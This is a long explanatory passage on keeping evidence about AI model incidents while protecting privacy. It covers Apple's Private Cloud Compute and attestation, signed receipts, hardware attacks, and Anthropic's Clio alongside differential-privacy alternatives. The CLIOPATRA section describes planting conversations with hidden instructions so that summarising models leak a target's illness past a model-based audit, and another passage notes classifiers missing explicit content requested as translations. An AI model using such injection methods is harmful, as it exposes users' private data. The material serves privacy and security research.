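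They argue first that keeping keys for the police would mean giving up forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each key immediately after use. Without it, a thief who breaks in today could read last month's messages. Exceptional access would also make software more complex and therefore more prone to flaws. The stored keys would attract criminals and foreign spies. Finally, if one government received access, others would demand it too, and companies would have to decide which to obey.

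The paper gives a real example of such abuse. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used a wiretapping feature in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen undetected to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister.

Arguments against exceptional access are strongest when only the sender and the recipient can read a message, because exceptional access adds a new reader. An ordinary chatbot company already processes the readable text of a conversation to answer it, and often stores a readable copy for weeks or longer. A sealed log lets fewer people read the conversation than a stored readable copy does.

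Incident investigators also need access less urgently than the police do. Abelson and colleagues say engineers would normally split such valuable keys among several holders or keep them offline, but police demands for rapid access make this impractical. An investigator studying why an assistant forwarded a letter can usually wait a few days for three holders to agree. The same delay could be fatal when a life is in danger, so this design would be a poor way to decide whether to call the police about someone like Jesse Van Rootselaar.

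The objection is much stronger for services that store nothing. A business with zero data retention would take on the risks of a 90-day archive and five new organisations. The paper also applies its analysis to systems that hold readable data, so a company that can already read its users' conversations cannot dismiss the objection on that ground. The paper cites the case of Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. Jurisdiction also remains a problem. Canadian investigators would have wanted Van Rootselaar's conversations from an American company, and a less democratic government could make a similar request about a dissident.

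Later researchers have tried to make exceptional access harder to abuse. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network, requires that the people deciding on a request be able to refuse it, for example to protect a journalist or whistleblower. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) describes a proposal by Wright and Varia that would force police to spend heavily on computing power to break the encryption. High costs discourage mass surveillance but would also favour rich agencies over an injured user, so letting independent holders refuse requests seems better suited to AI incidents.

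If an assistant is end-to-end encrypted so that even its maker cannot read the conversation, the objection applies almost in full, because the key-holders would be the first outsiders able to read it. The user could instead keep the only key and decide after an accident whether to share it, but might lose the key.

With an ordinary assistant, the design protects only the copy that the company seals. The company handles the readable conversation before sealing it and could keep another copy, which neither the hashes nor the split key would reveal. An outsider would need evidence of what software the company's servers were running to rule this out.

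## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac, using servers whose software outsiders can check. Apple has tried to make it technically impossible for these servers to keep conversations, whereas a business with a zero data retention agreement has to trust the provider to delete its data. Each device can also check a server's software before sending it anything. These protections greatly limit who can read a request, but they also leave an investigator with little evidence if an answer hurts someone.

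### Apple's requirements

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 introduction to the system, lists five requirements for servers that must read a request to answer it.

Apple calls its first requirement "stateless computation". PCC may use personal data only to answer the request and must then delete it, including any copies in logs or debugging files. Each server also generates a new random encryption key for its storage whenever it restarts and does not save the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

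"Enforceable guarantees" means that the technology, not just company policy, must impose these limits. In an ordinary data centre, the equipment that distributes requests among servers might record thousands of those requests while engineers fix a fault. In PCC, that equipment does not have the keys to decrypt the requests.

Apple's staff must have no privileged access, even during an outage. The servers have no interactive debugging tools and no remote shell, which would let staff type commands into them from another computer.

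"Non-targetability" means an attacker who takes over a few servers cannot steer a chosen person's requests to them. An outside company relays each request so that Apple does not see the device's internet address. The device proves it may use the service by presenting a token that does not identify its owner. It then encrypts the request for a small group of servers. The equipment that suggests this group has no information identifying the user.

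Finally, outsiders must be able to verify all this. Apple publishes the programs that run on PCC servers, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

### What the servers may log

PCC has no general-purpose logging system. Engineers must specify in advance what a log may contain, and a program on the server filters outgoing data. Apple says it may collect the approximate size of a request and its answer, the feature involved and the time taken, without linking them to the user's account. Engineers could learn from these figures that summaries had become slower after an update, but not that a summary had reversed a doctor's instruction.

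Even limited logs can create a weakness. Cyber Security News describes a flaw, CVE-2026-20685, that could have let an attacker alter files as a PCC server started and redirect sensitive operating data to an outside server. Apple paid the researcher who found it $150,000.

### How attestation works

Attestation is how a server proves which software it is running. When a PCC server starts, its hardware records a hash of the software it loads. The hardware signs this hash with a key that cannot leave the security chip and that Apple has certified after inspecting the server.

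Before sending a request, the user's device checks the certificate and the signature. It then looks for the same hashes in a public log of approved releases, from which Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. If the hashes match, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can open it. Apple says that if the device finds inconsistencies in the log, it does not send the request and alerts the user.

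Suppose an engineer secretly adds a line of code that saves every request. The altered program has a different hash, so devices will not send requests to it unless Apple adds that hash to the public log. If Apple does, researchers may find the extra line once the program is published. However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a program to publish it, so devices could use the altered program before any outsider had examined it.

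Attestation identifies a program but does not establish what the program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this by running two approved image-processing programs on imitation servers. Both returned identical versions of 27 photographs, but one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which a small version of the photograph could be reconstructed almost perfectly. They did not test Apple's servers or find that Apple does this. Their result depends on nobody noticing the extra code, so it is mainly an argument for examining the published programs closely.

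That is difficult, because Apple publishes the source code of only some components. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that PCC has no reproducible builds. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source code and get exactly the program that the company uses. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of 115 projects that use similar protected hardware, found that such builds are rare. For companies that want to keep their code private, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes instead that a trusted build tool certify that a particular program was built from source code with a particular hash.

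Apple publishes audits every three months, but they cover how the company sets up PCC servers, not the AI services that run on them, so they do not fill this gap.

Dittmar and colleagues also found problems with the tokens that keep users anonymous. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. Another value could reveal which requests came from the same device, although Apple limits this risk by giving the information needed to link them only to the server that processes the request.

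### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Most similar services use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. This lets a company process data privately on a rented computer. Apple's original PCC servers instead use Apple's own chips and lock down the whole machine.

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that combines AMD's trusted execution environment with a hardened version of Google's AI chips. Google discards the data when the session ends and gives its staff no emergency access. At launch, outsiders could check less of Google's system than they can of PCC. Google published hashes of its programs, and the security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed parts of the system, including what happens to data after a crash. Google planned to let outside experts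 inspect the attestation evidence later.

Meta announced WhatsApp's Private Processing in April 2025 for tasks such as summarising unread messages. It uses protected AMD and Nvidia hardware, and an outside relay hides users' internet addresses. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' devices, so the service adds a place where software can read them. Summarising a group chat also sends other members' messages to the server, although WhatsApp has a setting that blocks this.

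### The services in late 2026

In June 2026, Apple began running some PCC tasks on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and Nvidia chips. The models behind its new AI features draw on Google's Gemini technology. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still controls the software, and its devices trust only programs it has approved. The company said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. In July, *Apple just added a Google Cloud warning for your iPhone’s AI features* (Chawake, 2026) reported that Apple was adding a notice that appears before certain features send a prompt off the device.

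The requests may also have become more intimate. *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* (Ahmed, 2026) explains that Siri can now read a user's messages and emails to answer questions. ConductAtlas's copy of the contents list from Apple's security guide includes a tool that describes home security video and an agent with "bounded cross-request state". That phrase suggests that PCC holds some information between the turns of a conversation. If so, an investigator might need the earlier turns to explain a bad answer.

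Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes Google's plan to go further, with a persistent memory that works across a user's devices. This memory could preserve some evidence, but it may leave out the exact words that caused harm.

### What is left after an accident

Suppose a clinic emails a patient called Omar, "Do not take your blood thinner on Wednesday night." He asks his iPhone to summarise the email, and PCC returns, "Take your blood thinner on Wednesday night." He takes it and bleeds heavily during an operation on Thursday. PCC has deleted both the request and the summary.

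| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's email | Most of what PCC received | What PCC replied |
| Omar's screenshot | The summary, if the image is genuine | That nobody edited the image |
| A report exported from his iPhone | When he sent the request, which software handled it and possibly some text | Requests from outside the period it covers |
| The published software | What the release did with requests, and what Apple changed later | What the model wrote for Omar |
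| A rerun of the model | Whether the model makes this mistake, and how often | Whether it made the mistake on this occasion |

Omar would have to export the report quickly, because by default it covers only the last 15 minutes, according to Apple's instructions for the Mac. Users can choose seven days instead or turn the report off. He may not have known there was anything to export, because Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's devices sent emails to PCC for summarising without telling users. AppleInsider's *How to read the Apple Intelligence Report in iOS 18.1* calls the file "extremely user unfriendly", and heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* says it stayed empty for many users.

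A rerun is harder to interpret than it may seem. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same email can produce different summaries. If the model drops the word "not" once in every 200 summaries, the chance that 100 reruns all miss the mistake is:

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

An investigator would need about 600 reruns for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake. If it appears, Omar's account is more plausible but still unproven.

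Failing to reproduce the mistake would not prove him wrong either. If 10,000 reruns were all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that writes 10 million summaries a day would make about 3,000 such mistakes.

The investigator also needs the right model. Outsiders can run PCC's software on a Mac, but Apple supplies only demonstration models for this. Dittmar and colleagues managed to query the live service by turning off some of a Mac's security features. They repeated selected test questions between December 2025 and March 2026 and got the same results. This is encouraging, but most of the questions were multiple choice, and a long summary can vary in many more ways. Once Apple replaces a model, only Apple can rerun the old one, and only if it has kept a copy. A rule requiring companies to archive retired models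 would help investigators without making the companies store conversations.

Omar's email is an easy case because its text has not changed. If Siri had searched the web and told him a mountain road was open, the page it used might have changed by the next day. A calendar or message thread can change too. The iPhone could save a hash of each page Siri used, so an investigator could check whether an archived copy matched the original.

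### Message franking

Omar's copy of the summary would be much stronger evidence if he could prove that it came from PCC. Encrypted messaging services face a similar problem when a user reports abuse, because the company cannot read the message and the user could have invented it. In 2016 Facebook introduced a solution, message franking, for encrypted conversations in Messenger.

The sender's app chooses a random key, r, and uses it to calculate a tag from the message, m:

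t = HMAC(r, m)

HMAC is a type of hash that uses a key. The app encrypts the message and r for the recipient, and gives Facebook only the tag and the encrypted text. Facebook cannot work out the message from the tag. It uses its own secret key, K, to calculate a second tag that covers the first one and details such as the sender and recipient:

s = HMAC(K, t || details)

The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it produces t. If the message is abusive, the recipient can send Facebook the message, r and both tags. Facebook repeats the calculations, and if the results match, it knows that the sender sent those words.

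Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart (2017), in *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption*, defined what such a system must guarantee. A recipient must be unable to report a message the sender did not send, and a sender must be unable to send a message the recipient can read but not report. They proved that Facebook's method for text meets both conditions under standard assumptions. The next year, a team including Grubbs and Ristenpart found that a sender could send an image attachment that the recipient could see but not report. Facebook fixed the flaw.

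### A receipt for an assistant's reply

An AI company could issue similar proof for an assistant's replies. Before deleting Omar's request, the PCC server would calculate a separate tag for the email, the summary and anything it had retrieved. It would then sign the tags together with the software version and the time:

signature = Sign(k, t₁ || t₂ || ... || version || time)

Here k is the server's private signing key. Omar's iPhone would store the text, the random keys and the signature, and the server would keep nothing. After the operation, he could give an investigator the summary, its random key and the signed tags. The investigator would recalculate the summary's tag, check the signature and look up the software version in Apple's public log. Omar would not have to reveal anything else he had sent.

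The server uses a signature because anyone with the matching public key can check it. Only Facebook can check its second tag, so a company using Facebook's method would have to confirm evidence against itself. But a signature also makes stolen conversations more convincing. If an abusive partner copied someone's chats with an assistant, the victim could no longer dismiss them as fakes.

PCC already helps produce signed photographs. Husain and Nguyen explain that a system called Apple Reference Image sends a raw photograph to PCC, which checks that it came from a genuine iPhone camera, develops it and obtains a signature for the finished picture. Signing a reply would be a different task, but Apple has shown that its servers can process data and obtain a signature for the result.

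A signed reply can still mislead an investigator. A user might show a dangerous answer and hide the next one, in which the assistant corrected itself. Linking the signed replies in a hash chain would reveal that one was missing, unless it was the last reply and nobody else held the latest hash. The signature covers only what the server sent, so it would not reveal a fault in how the iPhone displayed the answer or read it aloud.

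The method fails if nobody has the user's copy, for example because the user deleted the conversation. If the user has died, the family may not be able to unlock the phone. The phone could keep a hidden copy of deleted chats for a few months, but then it would not really have deleted them.

It also depends on the person with the evidence wanting to share it, and someone who used an assistant to plan a crime would not want to. The police seized Jesse Van Rootselaar's phones and laptops, so signed receipts might have helped them if she had left her chats on a device they could open. However, the staff of a service like PCC could not have seen the conversations that led OpenAI to ban her. Apple has designed a way to act against abusive devices through their tokens, but Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple says it does not currently use it.

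People harmed by someone else's assistant have no copy either. In the clinic letter example, the woman's partner also lost control of his test results, but only she would have had the receipts.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation and signed receipts both depend on the server's hardware keeping its keys secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access to a server places a cheap device between the processor and its memory.

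The processors encrypt what they store in memory, but the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Attackers can use these patterns to work out secrets. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from recent Intel processors and undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer look like a protected one, and users' devices will send it their data.

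Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix. That limit is reasonable for a bank that trusts its data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it is less reassuring for a chatbot user who wants protection from the company running the servers, which may have physical access to them.

Some attacks do not need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA research centre published StackWarp, an attack that lets a malicious operator interfere with a protected program on AMD processors using only software. AMD issued updates to fix the flaw.

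The 2025 attacks did not test Apple's own chips, but PCC's Google Cloud servers use Intel and Nvidia technology of the kind that TEE.fail targeted. Apple says it supplements that technology with a tamper-evident list of the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. For components that an attacker could use to steal user data, it also requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors. One stolen key should therefore not be enough to impersonate such a server.

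The security firm Trail of Bits noted in *PCC* (2024) that non-targetability also limits the damage. If an attacker controls one of 10,000 servers, and a user's 20 daily requests go to servers at random, the attacker has about a 52 per cent chance of receiving at least one of that user's requests in a year. The attacker could therefore collect many people's requests but would have little chance of getting a particular conversation.

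A stolen signing key would also let someone forge receipts. Apple would then have to announce which server's key had leaked and when, and investigators could no longer rely on that server's signature alone. Omar's receipt would still be convincing if an independent service had timestamped it before the theft.

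## Clio and other summaries of many conversations

A signed receipt can prove what an assistant told one user, but not whether thousands of others received the same bad advice. To find that out, an investigator needs information from many conversations, though not necessarily their text. Anthropic's Clio uses AI models to read conversations and report only what groups of them have in common. Google has built systems that also add random noise to the results, to put a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about any one person.

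### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system turns a sample of conversations into a map of topics. It first extracts attributes, called "facets", from each conversation. Software calculates some facets directly, such as the number of turns. A model produces others by answering a question, such as what the user asked the assistant to do. For the man who asked a health app about his blood-pressure tablets, the answer might be "asked whether to stop taking blood-pressure medicine".

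Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It picks a centre for each cluster, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. The man's question would probably be grouped with others about stopping medicines.

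Next, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description for the cluster. Clio also groups the clusters into a hierarchy, so "stopping blood-pressure medicine" might come under "medication questions", and that under "health". Analysts can explore the clusters on a map and colour them by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81.

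Clio has four privacy layers. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private information. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes each cluster also has instructions to leave out private information. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

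### Tests of accuracy and privacy

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy by generating 19,476 artificial chats from known categories and checking whether Clio could recover the categories. It recovered them with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort than chats generated to fit a category.

The test also measured only how well Clio identifies topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures do not apply to questions about how Claude behaved or how a user felt. An investigator would often ask such questions, for example whether the assistant gave dangerous advice.

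To test privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and graded the text at each stage on a five-point scale, where 1 and 2 meant it contained private information. The amount of private information fell from stage to stage, and none of the final clusters contained any. But nobody in the test was trying to extract it.

### Safety uses

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio with fewer protections. They turn off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and can trace a cluster back to the accounts it came from. Only a few authorised staff can see these results.

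In one run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found that they belonged to an automated spam network. Clio also found a group of accounts that used the same complex prompt to generate sexual role-play, and another group that resold access to Claude. Because Clio compares meanings, it caught several attempts at misuse that a search for matching text would have missed. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster, so authorised staff reviewed the suspicious clusters before Anthropic removed the accounts.

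Clio can also help identify harms that nobody predicted. Anthropic ran it in the months before the 2024 US elections, and also after the October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find weaknesses in safety classifiers, including harmful conversations they fail to flag. It took a random sample of conversations, had a Claude model score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and compared the scores with the share of conversations flagged in each cluster. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when users asked for a translation. They also flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. This method treats the model's scores as correct, so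 it cannot reveal harms that both the model and the classifiers miss.

### How Anthropic uses Clio in 2026

Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights and now lets outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. When a study reveals misuse, Anthropic sends the aggregated results to its Safeguards team.

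The outside researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals, and Anthropic's staff checked every cluster first. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results. They identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

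An investigator would have to treat the cluster descriptions with caution. Anthropic says they tend to make problems sound worse than they are, so ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". A model asked what went wrong in each conversation, with no option to answer "nothing", will report a fault in all of them. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a change in a cluster's size between March and April may not reflect a change in the conversations. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

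Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, although about 10 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone like Daniel mentioned suicide late in a chat about his marriage, Clio could put the conversation in a cluster about relationships, where an analyst studying suicide risk would not find it.

### CLIOPATRA

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether an attacker could make Clio reveal a particular user's illness. It assumes that the attacker knows the user's age, gender and at least one symptom, knows which models Clio uses, and has a list of possible diseases. It also assumes that the attacker can create accounts, talk to the assistant and read the published cluster descriptions.

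The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. Hidden instructions in the planted text lead the summarising models to include the target's diagnosis in the cluster's description. The minimum cluster size doesn't protect the target, because most of the conversations in the cluster are the attacker's.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system, using 100 artificial medical chats as targets and 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset as background. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the disease in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for guesses made without Clio's output. An attacker who answered only when the description clearly matched the target answered in 17 per cent of cases and was right every time. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered in 65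 per cent of cases and was right in 98 per cent of those.

The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. Against Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could confidently identify the disease in 26 per cent of cases with 1,000 background conversations, 8 per cent with 10,000 and 2 per cent with 100,000. The last figure is based on only two of the 100 targets, so the true rate is uncertain.

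These experiments left out Clio's final audit, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately. They gave the auditing models 163 cluster descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease. The models flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half of them the best possible score, with the explanation that an age, a gender and a common illness do not identify anyone. Anthropic's own privacy test used the same five-point scale, so its clean result may partly reflect the scale's definition of private information.

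When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. In its August appendix, Anthropic argued that planting conversations is possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It reasoned that an outsider does not know a study's questions or dates until it is over, and that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the design in advance. They also tested a stealthier version that disguises the diagnosis as part of an innocent-looking topic, which a human reviewer might miss.

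Random sampling seems to be Anthropic's strongest defence. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, or one in 400. An attacker who wanted 50 planted conversations in the sample would need to plant about 20,000. That may be affordable, but the attacker cannot make Anthropic select the target's conversation, which also has only a one in 400 chance. Someone who had discussed the same illness in 40 conversations would be more exposed, with about a 10 per cent chance that at least one was sampled. A smaller company that analysed every conversation would not have this protection.

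### CanaryBench

A summary can also leak private information without an attack. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) considers someone who only reads the published summaries and looks for identifying details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted canaries, which are unique strings such as made-up email addresses and phone numbers, in about 60 per cent of them. Software then grouped the conversations by topic and described each group by quoting examples.

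Quoting conversations in cluster descriptions exposed only 51 of 1,835 canaries (planted strings), or about 3 per cent, but at least one appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. An incident report that quotes a typical conversation to illustrate a fault carries the same risk. Clio avoids much of it by writing its own descriptions.

Mehta then suppressed clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically removed text that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. Investigators would lose the smallest clusters, where a new or unusual fault might first appear.

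The perfect result partly reflects the design of the test, since the filter was set up to recognize canaries. It would not catch a description such as "a physics teacher from Portugal with lupus". Mehta presents the benchmark as a stress test, not as proof that a system is safe.

### Differential privacy

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions and on software recognising what is private. Differential privacy instead limits how much any one record can affect the published result, whatever the record contains. A program M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S:

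P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P is the probability over the program's random choices, and e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy because the result must be almost equally likely with or without the record. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, such as one in 100,000.

The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose 300 people in March asked a health app about their medicine and received dangerous advice. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the app's maker could add a random whole number, positive or negative, with each step away from zero 2.7 times less likely than the one before. The published count would be within 3 of the true count about 97 per cent of the time. If the count fell to 100 after an update, the improvement would still be obvious.

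### Urania

A count is simpler to publish than a description in words. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Research system that produces Clio-like descriptions with differential privacy. The system adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it measures cluster sizes, and it skips clusters that appear too small. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to the counts. The model that writes the description receives only the most common keywords and never reads the conversations.

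Liu and colleagues compared the topics in these descriptions with those that a simplified version of Clio found. The total ε in the table includes 1 for measuring cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |
| No noise | No noise | No limit | 91% |

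At the strongest privacy setting, Urania produced about 300 clusters, down from about 3,700 at the weakest. The descriptions also became vague. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania filed the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". That label would not help an investigator find out whether a fault affected Russian speakers.

Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, offers a weak formal guarantee. A result that has a 1 per cent chance without someone's conversation could have up to a 99 per cent chance with it. In practice, Urania seems to protect people better than this worst case. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked it with ε = 25, the share of confident answers that were correct fell from 100 per cent to between 15 and 51 per cent, depending on the models. With ε = 50, the attacker was still always right against Qwen models. Kairouz,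 one of Urania's designers, also helped write the paper describing the attack on Clio.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so someone who discusses an illness in 50 conversations has much less protection than someone who mentions it once.

### Google's Recorder system

Google uses a simpler method in Recorder, a speech transcription app for its Pixel phones. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google finds out what people record without letting its staff read the transcripts. The system takes transcripts only from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting.

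The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A service running in a trusted execution environment holds the keys and releases them only to those programs, which also run in protected hardware. There, a small language model assigns the transcript to a category, such as a reminder or a business meeting. The system counts the transcripts in each category, adds noise to the counts and releases only the noisy totals, with ε = 1 in Google's published example.

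Developers can change the model's question without weakening the guarantee, because the noise depends only on how much one contribution can alter the totals. Lagzdin and Ramage point out that even a question designed to single out one user would not reveal that user's answer.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits in more detail. The software treats each upload separately, so the guarantee covers a person's data as a whole only if it all arrives in a single upload. The hardware may also leak information through the length of encrypted data or the time a program takes to run. The key service deletes old keys so that nobody can decrypt expired uploads, but outsiders cannot verify that it does so on time.

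Google's system provides less detail than Clio because its developers receive only category totals, without descriptions of what happened. A total could show that Recorder's summaries are often inaccurate, but not which words it gets wrong. Tandon (2026) says in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that the system runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs per batch. Google hopes to use protected AI chips, which would allow larger models and more detailed analysis.

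### Semantic plans

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) proposes a way to produce written reports that are comparable from month to month. Analysts use public or separate data to fix a list of concepts before processing any private records. For a companion app, the list might include "user mentions self-harm" and "app shows no crisis number".

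Software divides at most one point among the concepts in each conversation, then totals each concept's points across conversations. It adds noise to the totals and releases a list of the highest-scoring concepts, which Razeghi calls a semantic plan. A language model writes a report from this plan alone, and a checking program rejects any statement the plan does not support.

The operator chooses ε. In the simplest version, with δ = 0 and a guarantee that covers one conversation, the average error in each total is 1/ε, or 1 point when ε = 1. To protect everything from one user, the system first limits how many points that user can contribute. With a limit of 5, the average error rises to 5 points at the same ε. Under that limit, someone who had 200 distressing conversations with the app would count no more than someone who had five.

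The fixed list causes the main loss of detail. If nobody put "assistant forwards medical letters" on the list, the report cannot include it, however often it happens. The checking program compares the report only with the plan, so it would not detect conversations that the software had misclassified. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and reviews of beauty products and restaurants, where people usually state their point sooner than they do with a companion app.

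### Why a private total cannot explain one case

In the earlier example, the man's daughter wants to know whether the health app told him to stop taking his tablets. Suppose the app's maker publishes a single noisy count, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, of the March conversations in which the app gave that advice. If a particular result has a 1 per cent chance without his record, then with his record its chance is at most:

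e¹ × 1% ≈ 2.7%

The daughter therefore cannot treat any result as proof, because the other conversations and the noise could also have produced it.

More background knowledge would not solve the problem. An investigator might know that exactly 299 other people received the advice, so that the true count is 300 if the man did too and 299 if he did not. If the investigator initially thinks the two equally likely, a published count of 300 or more raises the probability that the man received the advice to e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, and a count of 299 or less lowers it to 27 per cent. No published count could make the investigator more certain than that, so the investigator's best guess would still be wrong 27 per cent of the time. A real investigator would not know exactly how many other people received the advice, and would learn much less.

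Publishing the count repeatedly with fresh noise would let the investigator average out the noise, but each count would weaken the privacy protection. The values of ε add up, so ten counts at ε = 1 guarantee only ε = 10. Google's system therefore limits how many times it can use each upload. Raising ε until the daughter could get her answer would also expose the other people in the count.

A private total can still provide indirect evidence. If it shows that one version of the app gave the wrong advice to 95 per cent of people who asked about stopping their tablets, the man probably got the wrong advice too. That inference would be just as strong if his conversation had never been in the data. The total might help the daughter persuade a court to order a search for the original conversation, but it would not reveal what he had told the app about his health or whether the app had also told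 him to see a doctor.

### Which questions need the original log

The choice of tool depends on whether the investigator is asking about a pattern or an event.

| Question | What a summary can show | What needs the original log |
|---|---|---|
| Did bad medical advice become more common after an update? | The change in the rate, if the categories stay the same | Whether the model classified the advice correctly |
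| Are many accounts running one spam campaign? | A large cluster of similar requests, or a sudden rise in a topic | Which accounts took part and what they did |
| Does a companion app miss signs of self-harm? | How often no warning appeared, and with which model version | Why it missed them in a particular conversation |
| Why did an assistant forward a woman's clinic letter? | Whether similar incidents are common | The hidden instruction, the reasoning trace and the tool calls |
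| Should OpenAI have called the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar? | How often the company referred similar accounts | Her conversations and the reviewers' notes |

Coordinated misuse is easy to detect even with strong privacy. If 500 accounts each contribute one conversation to a spam campaign, they raise a count by 500, far more than the noise at ε = 1. Identifying the accounts requires a system that keeps links to them, like Anthropic's safety version of Clio. Both systems may miss a single dangerous user, and Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding one case of extreme misuse.

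Investigators also have to ask their questions while the conversations still exist. A company that deletes chats after 30 days can keep a count of dangerous medical advice for years, but only if someone counted it during that time. When the man's daughter discovers the app in June, its maker may be able to look up how many people received bad advice in March. It could not find out how many of them were taking blood-pressure tablets unless it had kept the conversations or already counted those cases.
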